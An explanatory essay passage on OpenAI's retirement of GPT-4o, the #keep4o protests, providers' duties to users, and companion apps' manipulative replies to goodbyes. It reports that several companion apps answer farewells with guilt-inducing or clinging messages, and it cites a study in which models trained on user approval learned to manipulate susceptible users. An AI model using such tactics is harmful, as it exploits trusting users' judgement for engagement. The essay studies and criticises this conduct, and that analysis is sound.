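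Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted them into categories. About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among those, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a post could count towards two reasons.

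The campaigners wanted more than the model's return. Among the posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. These figures are provisional because Wu has not yet checked the coding of the demands. The coding of the reasons has been checked by one person, who recoded 200 posts with moderate to good agreement.

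### What a hashtag leaves out

Both studies found their posts by searching for a slogan that calls for GPT-4o to stay. People who preferred GPT-5 or barely noticed the change had little reason to use the slogan, and people too embarrassed to grieve in public would be missing as well. The 27% that expressed attachment is therefore a share of the posts in one campaign, not of GPT-4o's users.

People who post a lot also count for more in these numbers. The accounts Wu studied published about ten posts each on average, so one determined campaigner could count as much as dozens of people who posted once. Lai kept posts from organisations and automated accounts, so not every account represents a person. People on X are also writing for an audience, which may encourage them to exaggerate their grief or anger.

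Even if each of Wu's accounts belonged to a different daily user of GPT-4o, they would make up only about 6% of Fortune's 100,000. The other 94% might have been just as upset or might not have cared. A survey of randomly chosen subscribers before and after 13 February, which OpenAI was in the best position to run, would have been much better evidence of users' reactions than any number of posts.

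### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many campaigners complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this by sending identical messages to GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a lonely retiree's growing dependence on AI. They ran each script five times on each model, producing 2,100 replies. Another AI system scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

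Three of the measures matter most here. Empathy means recognising and validating feelings. Crisis detection means noticing that someone may be in danger and responding properly. Advice safety means avoiding harmful advice and leaving medical decisions to professionals.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | not significant (p = .115) |
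| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | p = .001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | p < .001 |

The newer models scored about the same as GPT-4o on empathy, higher on crisis detection and lower on advice safety. The gaps were large in some scripts. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described being in distress, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

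Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. But o4-mini, whose empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, never had a comparable following. They answer that few people used o4-mini for personal conversation, which may be right but leaves their explanation untested.

The study's biggest problem is that the researchers instructed all three models to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference if the newer models were colder by default. They also used the API, so the models had none of ChatGPT's instructions or stored memories, and no history with the person. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that free users were getting, and not the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

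The scoring has weaknesses too. No clinician has checked the scores, which came from a platform owned by Michael Keeman's company. The median empathy score was 9 for every model, which left little room at the top of the scale to tell them apart.

The study is fair evidence that the newer models can respond with as much empathy as GPT-4o when asked to, and it gives reason to worry about how reliably GPT-4o noticed a crisis. But it can't show that users imagined the change. A new doctor may be as kind as the old one and still feel like a stranger, and OpenAI itself accepted that people preferred GPT-4o's style.

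### Customers, mourners or a warning?

The campaign can be seen most simply as customers complaining about a service they had paid for. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". The campaigners had a good case that the notice was too short, because it is hard to see how fifteen days could be "plenty". A business that had built its work around GPT-4o could have made the same complaint, since it doesn't depend on any claim about friendship with a chatbot.

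A right to keep GPT-4o permanently is harder to justify on those grounds. Companies discontinue software all the time, and supporting an old model costs money. Whether attachment gives users a stronger claim depends on what providers owe the people who rely on them, and counting posts can't settle that question.

Others see people in grief who deserve care. Lai argues that companies which build companion-like assistants should plan how these relationships end, for instance with archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry part of the relationship over to a new one. OpenAI did not always show such care. Wu records that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5, and that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that November, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Both incidents may have seemed funny or refreshingly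 blunt inside the company, but they must have read very differently to someone who thought they were losing a friend.

Users' grief is a strong reason to withdraw a model gradually, but a much weaker reason to keep it indefinitely. Similarly, a doctor taking a patient off a sedative will usually reduce the dose slowly, because stopping suddenly can itself do harm.

VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was a sign of danger, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement. Training on users' approval could produce a model that people defend whether or not it is good for them, even if the model has no plan to survive.

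The protests alone are weak evidence that GPT-4o manipulated its users. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry customers got the old one back within three months, and nobody took their anger as a sign of manipulation. If defending a product counted as proof of manipulation, no satisfied user could give evidence in its favour. Better evidence would be that attached users were worse off than similar people who had switched, or that GPT-4o had encouraged them to campaign. Neither study of the hashtag measured either.

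The critic's argument about the pressure on companies is stronger. In late August 2025, a few weeks after launching GPT-5, OpenAI listed lower levels of unhealthy emotional reliance among the new model's improvements over GPT-4o, as Wu notes. By then the company had brought GPT-4o back in response to the protests, and it kept selling access until the following February. OpenAI may have judged that the risk was acceptable, or that losing the model suddenly would be worse for users. But a company with unhappy subscribers has a financial reason to reach either conclusion, and a stronger one when those subscribers are attached to the model.

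When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it cited better replacements and low use rather than safety. Neither of those reasons required it to act within fifteen days. OpenAI could have given users longer unless it thought GPT-4o was dangerous for some of them, in which case it should have told them so.

### What providers promise now

OpenAI's clearest promises are to developers. It gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API and at least three months for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. Preview models may get only two weeks' notice.

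OpenAI has not always met these terms. On 14 October 2026 it gave notice that the last two GPT-4o versions are due to shut down three months later, and its list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period. A developer complained about this on OpenAI's forum later that month.

OpenAI has promised ChatGPT's own users that it will be clear about what is changing and when, but that promise sets no minimum notice period. Its practice has improved, though. In May 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, both older models.

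Continued access to a retired model mostly goes to organisations. Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets those customers switch on selected older models for a limited time. These arrangements make sense for a company that has to test its software, but someone who talks to ChatGPT for companionship is unlikely to negotiate for dedicated capacity.

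A company can keep a retired model without letting anyone use it. OpenAI's retirement policy doesn't commit to keeping retired models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some users value particular models. The commitment makes it possible to bring a model back one day, but it doesn't give users access in the meantime. Anthropic's developer documentation at the time also promised at least 60 days' notice before a retirement.

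Some campaigners wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that anyone with suitable hardware could run it. This would protect users from the company's future decisions more completely than any notice period. But once people were running the model on their own machines, OpenAI could not repair a version that missed signs of a crisis, or pass those conversations to a better model.

People who build their own assistants can move them to another model. Borges holds Liv's character file and memories himself, so he could do this if Anthropic retired the version of Claude that Liv runs on. His friends might not notice, or they might feel that someone else was using Liv's name. Most ChatGPT users don't have the skill or time to set this up. The most useful change for them would be to get the same six months' notice that OpenAI promises developers, with a safety exception that the company has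 to explain whenever it uses it.

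## Who owes what to whom?

Some GPT-4o users thought that OpenAI owed them more than fifteen days' notice, and some Replika users thought that they owed their Replika something. Strong feelings can't settle either claim, because a duty needs a reason that holds whether or not anyone feels bound by it. A man may feel guilty about throwing away his childhood teddy bear, though he owes the bear nothing. He may also forget about £50 he borrowed from a colleague and feel no guilt, but he still owes the money.

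### Feeling obliged to an assistant

People usually return a favour because somebody went to trouble for them and would benefit from the return. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, assume that today's AI systems have no conscious experience. If so, an assistant that helps someone with a CV hasn't gone to trouble and doesn't benefit from being thanked. It can still act as though it had done a favour. Earp and colleagues quote the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe, who calls this "faux" reciprocity and warns that it prompts people to give something back.

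A user who feels indebted to an AI companion may tell it more about herself or renew her subscription, which benefits the company rather than the companion. She may also spend an evening on it that she could have spent with a friend who really had done her a favour.

Assistants can also make people feel bound to obey. Earp and colleagues compare an AI system that gives orders with a girl who bosses her older siblings around. They may play along, but her orders don't oblige them to do anything. Earp and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could ever have real authority, which may require the ability to take moral responsibility for one's decisions. But they think people could easily feel bound by its orders anyway. If an AI teacher explains things well and is kind to struggling pupils, the class may feel they ought to hand in their homework when it tells them to. They probably ought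 to, but only because their school and parents expect it.

### Does a user owe the assistant anything?

John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, thinks that people could owe duties to a machine. In "Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle" (2020), he starts from the fact that nobody can look inside another person's mind. We infer from our friends' behaviour that they feel pain, and we treat this as enough evidence that they matter morally. Danaher argues that we should apply the same standard to machines, so if a robot behaves roughly like a being that we already agree matters, we should give it the same moral standing. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence, so he can accept that consciousness is what ultimately matters while holding that behaviour is enough to recognise it.

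We know more about a chatbot than how it behaves. Jilles Smids objected to Danaher in 2020 that we should ask what best explains the behaviour. When a friend cries, the best explanation is usually that she is upset. When a companion chatbot writes that it will miss its user, a better explanation is that developers trained a model on human writing and a company set it up to play an affectionate partner. This objection seems right about present chatbots, but it would be weaker against a future system that showed distress nobody had trained it to imitate.

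Danaher's view gives people little reason to feel too guilty to leave a companion. Rejected people do much more than send a few sad messages. They lose sleep, tell their friends and remember the rejection a year later, whereas the Slovenian woman's Replika lost all record of their quarrel when she erased it. Even a companion that passed Danaher's test would have only the claims of a friend or partner, and people may leave friends and partners, though they should do it honestly and without cruelty.

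Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes the Munich philosopher Sven Nyholm as cautiously permissive, holding that relationships between people and robots can be genuine but are asymmetric. According to Lange, Nyholm later argued that AI systems lack vulnerability, irreplaceability and projects of their own. On this view, a woman who leaves her AI companion after two years is ending something real, and her sadness isn't a mistake. But she has nothing to feel guilty about, because she hasn't hurt the companion or spoiled any plans it had.

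Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, denies that people owe machines anything. Her 2010 essay has a deliberately provocative title, "Robots Should Be Slaves", by which she means that robots are tools that people own. People design and build robots and choose their goals, so people are responsible for everything about them, including whether anyone feels obliged to them. Bryson worries that treating robots as persons diverts care from human beings and lets makers and owners avoid responsibility. For her, a user's guilt toward an AI companion is a fault in the product, because the company could have designed the companion not to cause it.

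People own dogs and still owe them decent treatment, so ownership alone doesn't prove Bryson's point that we owe machines nothing. Her better argument is that we choose what to build and should avoid building machines that need anything from us. This is good advice for a company, but it wouldn't help one that had already built such a machine without realising it.

None of these views gives the user a duty to stay. If she thinks there is a small chance that her companion can suffer, an easy precaution such as a monthly backup is reasonable, but giving up her friends isn't. She might also have duties that concern the assistant but aren't owed to it. The man who treated ChatGPT well because he feared he would otherwise come to mistreat people would have a good reason if he were right about the effect. Earp and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Burton and Gaskin that found that politeness to digital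 assistants made no difference to politeness to people.

### Lange's argument about providers

Danaher, Nyholm and Bryson disagree about what a machine is and what follows from that. Lange argues that we should first ask who controls it. His argument is about what companies owe their users, and he intends it to hold whatever AI systems turn out to be like inside.

Lange starts with ordinary friendship. Friends make commitments, confide in each other and make up after quarrels. He argues that these practices presuppose three conditions, and that AI companions meet none of them.

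| Condition | What it requires | Why a companion fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | What each party contributes comes from that party, not from an outsider's specifications | The provider sets the companion's tone, limits and style |
| Non-control | No outsider can decide at will how either party behaves | An update can change the companion's manner overnight |
| Non-substitutability | No outsider can replace either party while the relationship officially continues | A new model can take over the old chat history |

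A friend can be independent even though her upbringing shaped her, because her kindness is now her own and nobody can reset it. An AI companion's replies also vary, but only within limits that the provider sets and can change. Non-control likewise allows some influence. An employer can dictate a friend's working hours and a therapist can influence her outlook, but neither can rewrite her character the way Luka rewrote Replika's. Non-substitutability failed for GPT-4o's users when a newer model continued their old conversations, whereas a patient whose doctor retires at least knows that she is starting again with someone new.

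Lange calls the result "unilateral relationship revision power". The provider can change how the companion behaves, and the user can't hold anyone to account for it within the relationship, because a complaint to the companion doesn't reach the people who made the change. He compares this to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him, so if she asked Christian to answer for them, she would be asking someone who didn't write them.

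This power isn't wrong by itself. The maker of a calculator app has much the same control over its product, and nobody objects. Lange argues that it becomes wrong when the provider also designs the product so that people rely on it as they would on a friend. He borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that if you deliberately lead someone to rely on you, you take on obligations about that reliance. Lange imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust and hears about her fears and her family. The adviser can't then excuse himself by saying that he never formally promised anything. If his firm supplied the scripts and techniques he used to win her trust, the firm has obligations too. A company is in the same position as the firm when it gives an AI companion a name, a memory and a warm manner so that people will rely on it.

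Even if the firm met these obligations by giving proper notice and fair compensation, Lange thinks it would still be wrong to encourage clients to expect a lasting personal relationship while keeping the power to reassign the adviser at any time. He calls such a design *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a serious moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. A companion that did a great deal of good for isolated people might therefore be justified overall, but its provider would still owe them safeguards.

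Lange describes three consequences for users. When a companion tells a woman going through a divorce that it will be there for her, nobody in the conversation has made a commitment (he calls this normative hollowing). When she confides in it, a company decides what happens to her secrets, and she can't confront that company as she would a friend (displaced vulnerability). If an update makes the companion cold, nobody in the conversation can apologise or explain (structural irreconcilability). Even restoring the old version, as Luka did for some users, is a product decision.

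His design principles try to make up for this from outside the conversation:

- Providers shouldn't let a companion make promises such as "I'll always be here for you" unless they are willing to stand behind them.
- They should separate their commercial interests from decisions about changing a companion. This could involve independent review of updates, compulsory notice and limits on making money from intimate disclosures.
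- They should either avoid implying that a companion will last or help users when it doesn't, for example with warning of changes to its personality, a period in which to opt out, and a way to take their chat history elsewhere.

Lange accepts that these measures would reduce the problem but not remove it. He also thinks a company has a weaker version of the same duty if it can foresee that people will confide in its general-purpose assistant and lets them continue. The argument doesn't apply to a companion that users run and control on their own computers, because no outsider can revise it.

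Borges can rewrite the character of his assistant, Liv, whenever he likes, but he is a member of the group chats, so his friends can complain to him there. They can't do that with Anthropic, which controls the underlying model.

### Do Lange's replies succeed?

Companies can object that they have been open with their users, since their terms of service allow them to change the product and everybody knows that a companion is software. Lange replies that a contract clause doesn't cancel the expectations that months of attentive conversation create, and that companies design companions to keep the knowledge that they are software from governing how users respond. Kim and colleagues' study gives him some support, because the adolescents rated a chatbot as fairly human-like even after it mentioned that AI has no feelings.

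This is a good reply to small print, but not to every kind of disclosure. Lange's argument requires users' expectations to be warranted as well as natural. Suppose a companion reminded its user every month, in the chat, that the company might replace its model, and told her the date as soon as one was set. If she still expected the companion to last for ever, she would deserve sympathy, but it is hard to see how her expectation would be warranted. Lange's claim that the design stays wrong even when the company meets its other obligations is therefore difficult to defend when the company is this frank.

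Earp and colleagues point out that frankness has a drawback. Constant reminders may upset people who want to feel cared for, while rare ones may mislead them into disclosing more than they otherwise would. Companies can decide how often to give these reminders, though they may dislike having to choose.

Fiction raises a different problem, since novelists have complete control over characters whom readers love. When Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, many readers were upset, but he hadn't broken a duty to them. Lange replies that a companion talks with its user over a long period in a way that invites trust and commitment, which Holmes never did with his readers.

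The reply works for novels, but the line between a companion and interactive fiction isn't sharp. The woman who modelled her companion on a jealous former boyfriend wrote part of its character herself. The company did less to create her expectations, so by Lange's reasoning it owes her less than it owes someone whose companion came with the promises already written.

Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI as "layered" because a third party sets the terms, as parents do when they hire a nanny. The parents decide her duties and can dismiss her, but her relationship with the child can still be real. Lange replies that the parents control the job and not the person. They can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to find another nanny, whereas a provider can change an AI companion's temperament.

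That difference is real, but it may not matter most to the child. Parents who dismiss a much-loved nanny overnight and forbid her to say goodbye treat their child badly, even though the nanny was her own person throughout. Earp and colleagues emphasise the parents' motives instead. Caring parents would want to prepare the child for the change for the child's own sake, while a provider may do the same for its users only when it is profitable. Much of what providers owe users, such as notice and help with the transition, therefore seems to follow from users' dependence on them, whether or not Lange's three conditions are met. The conditions explain a narrower fact, that a user can feel betrayed and find nobody in the conversation to blame.

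### A tutor that becomes a confidant

Suppose a 14-year-old boy uses an AI tutor to learn programming. One evening he tells it that his parents are separating, and within a month he is talking to it about them most nights. What the provider owes him now depends partly on what kind of relationship this is.

Earp and colleagues analyse relationships by four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything in return. Transaction means exchanging benefits and keeping track of who has given what. Hierarchy means that one party has authority over the other, and mating covers sex and romance. Each kind of relationship combines these functions differently and rules some out. Reinecke and Earp's *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Americans expected a good deal of care between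 siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. Such expectations were better than genetic relatedness or social closeness at predicting which actions people would judge wrong. For example, people thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order from a boss than from a friend, and worse to ignore the emotional needs of a friend than those of a boss.

A teacher cares for a student and also has authority over him, which a close friend does not. The boy has started to relate to the tutor more as a friend than as a teacher, but nobody has told him what has changed. If he tells it that he has been hurting himself, he may expect it to keep his secret as a friend would, while his parents would expect it to alert an adult as a teacher would. Earp and colleagues suggest that an AI tutor could give limited emotional support, with clear boundaries to stop it from becoming a friend in ways that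 interfere with teaching.

But people may not give an AI tutor the authority of a human teacher. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, asked 432 US adults to imagine relationships ten years from now, either between two people or between a person and a superintelligent AI. Participants thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher. They also tended to resist applying norms of care and romance to AI. These are opinions about an imagined future, and the boy may feel quite differently about the tutor he is using at eleven at night.

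The relational norms model describes what people expect, and Earp and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show whether those expectations are right. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues try to answer the moral question more directly. They look for a minimum standard that a relationship with an assistant must meet, and leave people free to decide what they want beyond it. They derive it from four values, and also mention a young person who confides in a coding tutor. Applied to the boy, the values raise these questions:

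- Benefit: does the tutor's advice about his parents help him, or could it harm him?
- Flourishing: does it help him to think and grow, or does it just agree that everything is his father's fault?
- Autonomy: does he understand what it stores, and could he stop talking to it if he wanted to? Valid consent requires the capacity to decide, freedom from pressure and enough information, and a 14-year-old may lack all three.
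- Care: if he has come to depend on it, what will the provider do for him when his school cancels the subscription?

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the conversations do him good, he understands what the tutor stores, the tutor encourages him to ring his aunt, and the provider has a plan for when the service ends. Manzini and colleagues' four values then give little reason to call the relationship inappropriate. Earp and colleagues would still have reason to worry that the tutor had left its role. They also note that a caring tutor can affect a child's relationship with his parents even if everyone still thinks of it as a tutor.

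The relational norms model is more useful for deciding how the tutor should reply tonight, because it draws attention to what the boy might mistakenly expect. Manzini and colleagues' values are better for deciding whether the arrangement should continue. Refusing to discuss anything but programming would keep the tutor in its role, but would be cold to a child whose parents are separating. The tutor could respond kindly, check that he is safe, explain who can read what he writes and help him think of an adult to talk to.

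### Loyalty like a doctor's

The boy's tutor now holds the kind of information that people usually give to a doctor or a lawyer. The law treats these professionals as fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest because that person depends on them and can't easily check their work. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016) that some companies that collect personal data should have similar duties. Their users are also vulnerable, because the companies invite their trust and know a great deal about them, while users know little about what the companies do with their data.

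Balkin's information fiduciaries would owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty, but their duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A search engine, for example, wouldn't have to warn a user about his cholesterol. But a company wouldn't be allowed to win people's trust and then use what it learned against them. In an article for The Atlantic, also from 2016, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a mapping app that recommends a route to the airport because a pancake restaurant has paid to have drivers pass its door.

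Balkin was writing about search engines and social networks, but his comparison fits companions better. If a woman tells a companion that she hasn't slept since her divorce, a loyal provider could use this to give her a better answer, but not to offer her a more expensive subscription at three in the morning. Lange adds that doctors mostly treat vulnerabilities that patients already have, whereas a companion's design helps create the user's vulnerability. He concludes that this makes the provider's obligations stronger.

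Manzini and colleagues are more cautious. They think the reasons behind doctors' duties apply to AI developers when people depend on an assistant for essential needs, though they don't claim that the duties themselves apply directly. They imagine a visually impaired person who turns down a place on a support programme because an assistant already helps her find her way around the city. If the developer then withdrew the assistant, she would have neither. Private companies' duties of loyalty are often largely to their shareholders, but Manzini and colleagues argue that developers in this position owe users more than companies usually accept.

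Lina Khan and David Pozen's central objection in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019) is that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If directors also owed loyalty to users, they would have to serve two groups whose interests often conflict, because Facebook made nearly all its money from advertising, which depends on collecting data and holding people's attention. They argue that a strong duty to users would threaten the whole business, while a weak one would change little and make the company look trustworthy.

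Balkin replied in 2020 that directors' duties to shareholders have always had to stay within the law. A company can't pollute a river even if its shareholders would profit, and a law that required loyalty to users would limit directors in the same way. This answers the legal part of the objection but leaves the financial incentive in place. Charging a subscription instead of selling advertising would only partly help, because a loyal companion would sometimes encourage its user to rely on it less, and she might then cancel.

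Directors who had to follow a vague duty of loyalty would probably interpret it in the way that cost least. Specific rules, such as a ban on using confidences to sell things or a minimum notice period, would be harder to evade. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a general promise of loyalty, but not a reason to let companies use people's secrets against them.

### What users owe other people

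An assistant's user can also wrong people who never chose to deal with it. Manzini and colleagues note that a relationship with an assistant may be inappropriate even if it benefits the user, for instance if she neglects relatives who depend on her. A man who stays at home on a Friday evening to reassure an AI companion that acts jealous usually wrongs no one, because he doesn't owe his friends every Friday. But he would wrong his daughter if he had promised to collect her that evening.

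Confidences are more difficult. Suppose a friend tells you that she has had a miscarriage, and you ask ChatGPT how to comfort her. You have a good motive, and people have long asked relatives for this kind of advice. But a company may now hold a record of her loss, and she can't find or delete it because it isn't in her account. You could get the same advice without giving her name, so you should normally leave it out. You can't leave names out when an assistant reads a whole group chat, which is one reason to ask everyone in the chat before adding one.

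People who pass on an assistant's advice owe others some honesty about where it came from, at least when a mistake could do harm, as with the false advice about the measles vaccine. The duty is much weaker for a recipe, since the family will soon find out whether it works.

Manzini and colleagues leave open how far their values apply to relationships that people haven't chosen, which they compare to our relationship with a best friend's partner. The woman whose baby photo got no reaction from Liv had this kind of relationship with it. Liv probably owed her nothing. Borges had brought Liv into the chat and could change how it behaved, so if anyone owed her an explanation, he did. Balkin's later work, "The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data" (2017), gives companies duties to the public as well as to their customers, which might cover people like her when the assistant is commercial.

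Scanlon's principle about reliance applies to users as well as companies. If a woman sets up an assistant to remind her father to take his heart tablets, he may stop keeping his own list. If he does, she owes him a warning and a new list before she cancels the subscription.

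## How can an assistant manipulate the person who trusts it?

A man who relies on an assistant to remind him to take his heart tablets lets it influence him for a purpose he accepts, but the company behind it may have other purposes. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons, though philosophers disagree about how to tell it from ordinary influence.

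### Three tests and one sentence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in "Online Manipulation" (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator steers someone's decision without her noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness in how she decides.

In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), Robert Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that each have a right setting. A manipulator tries to move one to a wrong setting, for instance by making someone feel guiltier than she has reason to. He can do this openly. Most people notice when an aunt is trying to make them feel guilty, but they often feel guilty anyway.

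Michael Klenk proposes a test for manipulation in "(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless" (2022). On his view, manipulators want a certain effect and don't care whether their method helps the other person see good reasons for it.

Suppose a woman gets up to go home after an evening with a friend, and he says, "You're leaving already?" The next night she says goodbye to a companion app, and it replies with the same words.

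She can read both sentences, so neither is hidden in the obvious sense. She knows why her friend spoke, but she probably doesn't know whether the company behind the app uses the line because it keeps people talking. The hidden-influence test therefore applies to the app only if a message's purpose counts as part of its influence. It should, because knowing the purpose would change how she took the words.

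By Noggle's test, the friend has done nothing wrong if he is really disappointed. Her slight guilt fits the situation because he minds that she is going. If the app has no feelings, the same guilt is a mistake because nobody minds. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, by Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, describes a general version of this mistake, in which a user credits a chatbot with a social role that requires abilities it doesn't have. Ferrario and colleagues argue that joining in the role-play lets the mistake happen, although some researchers had hoped that thinking of a chatbot as playing a part would make people less likely to take it for a person.

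Klenk's test depends on how the friend and the app respond to her reason for leaving. If she tells her friend that she starts work at six, he will probably accept that she has to go. If the app would send the same message whatever reason she gave, it fails the test. This test is the most practical of the three for AI, because researchers can give an app a good reason for leaving and see whether its reply changes.

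### Does anyone have to intend it?

Noggle thought that whether an influence is manipulative depends on the intention behind it. A language model may have no intentions, in which case only the people who build or run it could be manipulators on his account.

A process that selects messages for their effect can produce manipulative ones that nobody planned. Suppose a company's software tries a hundred ways of answering a goodbye and automatically keeps whichever holds users longest. If replies that cause guilt do best, the app will use them because of their effect on people, even though nobody wrote them to cause guilt and the model need not understand what guilt is.

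Training can also make an assistant manipulative when the reward depends on users' reactions. In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback", Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to give manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest. The study shows that this can happen without malicious intent from the designers, though it doesn't show that any company has trained a product this way.

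The company in the invented example could fairly be called careless, because it wanted longer chats and didn't ask how its software got them. It becomes more responsible once somebody sees the figures and leaves the replies unchanged.

### How companion apps respond to goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. An announcement of a talk on the research in August 2026 (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*) doesn't mention a journal.

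The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched 25,658 conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a well-being app, and with an AI companion from an earlier experiment. Most people apparently stop typing without saying goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in over half of the longest ones. Part of that rise may be due to the search method, because the software searched whole conversations and longer ones have more places for "bye" to appear.

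For the main audit, De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbye messages from each of six companion apps. PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.ai's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. None of Flourish's replies were manipulative. The published average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

GPT-4o played the user in these conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before sending a goodbye, so no person received any of the replies. But the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "1,200 real farewells", and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) refers to conversations in which "users announced their intent to leave". Simulated users are a reasonable way to test how an app behaves with a newcomer, but they reveal much less about how it behaves with someone who has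 talked to it every night for a year.

Two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative, using six categories they had drawn up from those replies. They agreed almost every time, but someone who hadn't devised the categories might have judged "You're leaving already?" more leniently. The goodbyes quoted in the paper, such as "I think I'll log off now", also give no reason for leaving. If the others were similar, we can't tell from the audit whether the apps would have let a user go who said they had a bus to catch.

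De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the replies arose because companies optimised their models for retention, because companies wrote instructions to this effect, or by accident. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create many of Character.ai's characters and may be responsible for some of the possessiveness.

### Eighty seconds and three messages

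The researchers then tested whether the replies work on people. The three samples total 3,458 US adults, though the abstract gives 3,300. About a third of the participants only read a short exchange.

In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. They then saw a notice that the required time was over and were asked to choose a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results and each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

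| Reply to goodbye | Share in audit | Extra seconds in chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

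(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The remaining tactic, which the experiments left out, was to carry on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.)

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The widely quoted figure of up to 14 times more engagement is based on the number of messages people sent after "one more thing". The ratio is so large because nearly everyone who got the neutral reply left at once. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds, while "You're leaving already?" added less than one message and 27 seconds.

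Much of this extra engagement came from people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative message, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of the replies were polite, 31% curious and 15% hostile. One person reassured a pleading Jessie with "You take care of yourself too". Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

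However, the participants were following a notice to say goodbye rather than their own decision to leave, and some may have been happy to go on chatting. A person who has to collect a child from school might not keep chatting with Jessie for another 80 seconds.

### Curiosity, anger and the missing guilt

Participants rated how they had felt just after Jessie's last reply. After "one more thing", curiosity accounted for part of the increase in time, messages and words. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words after each of the five tactics, but not for the extra time, which suggests that angry people stopped to object and then left. Enjoyment explained none of the increase, so it is hard to defend the replies by saying people liked them.

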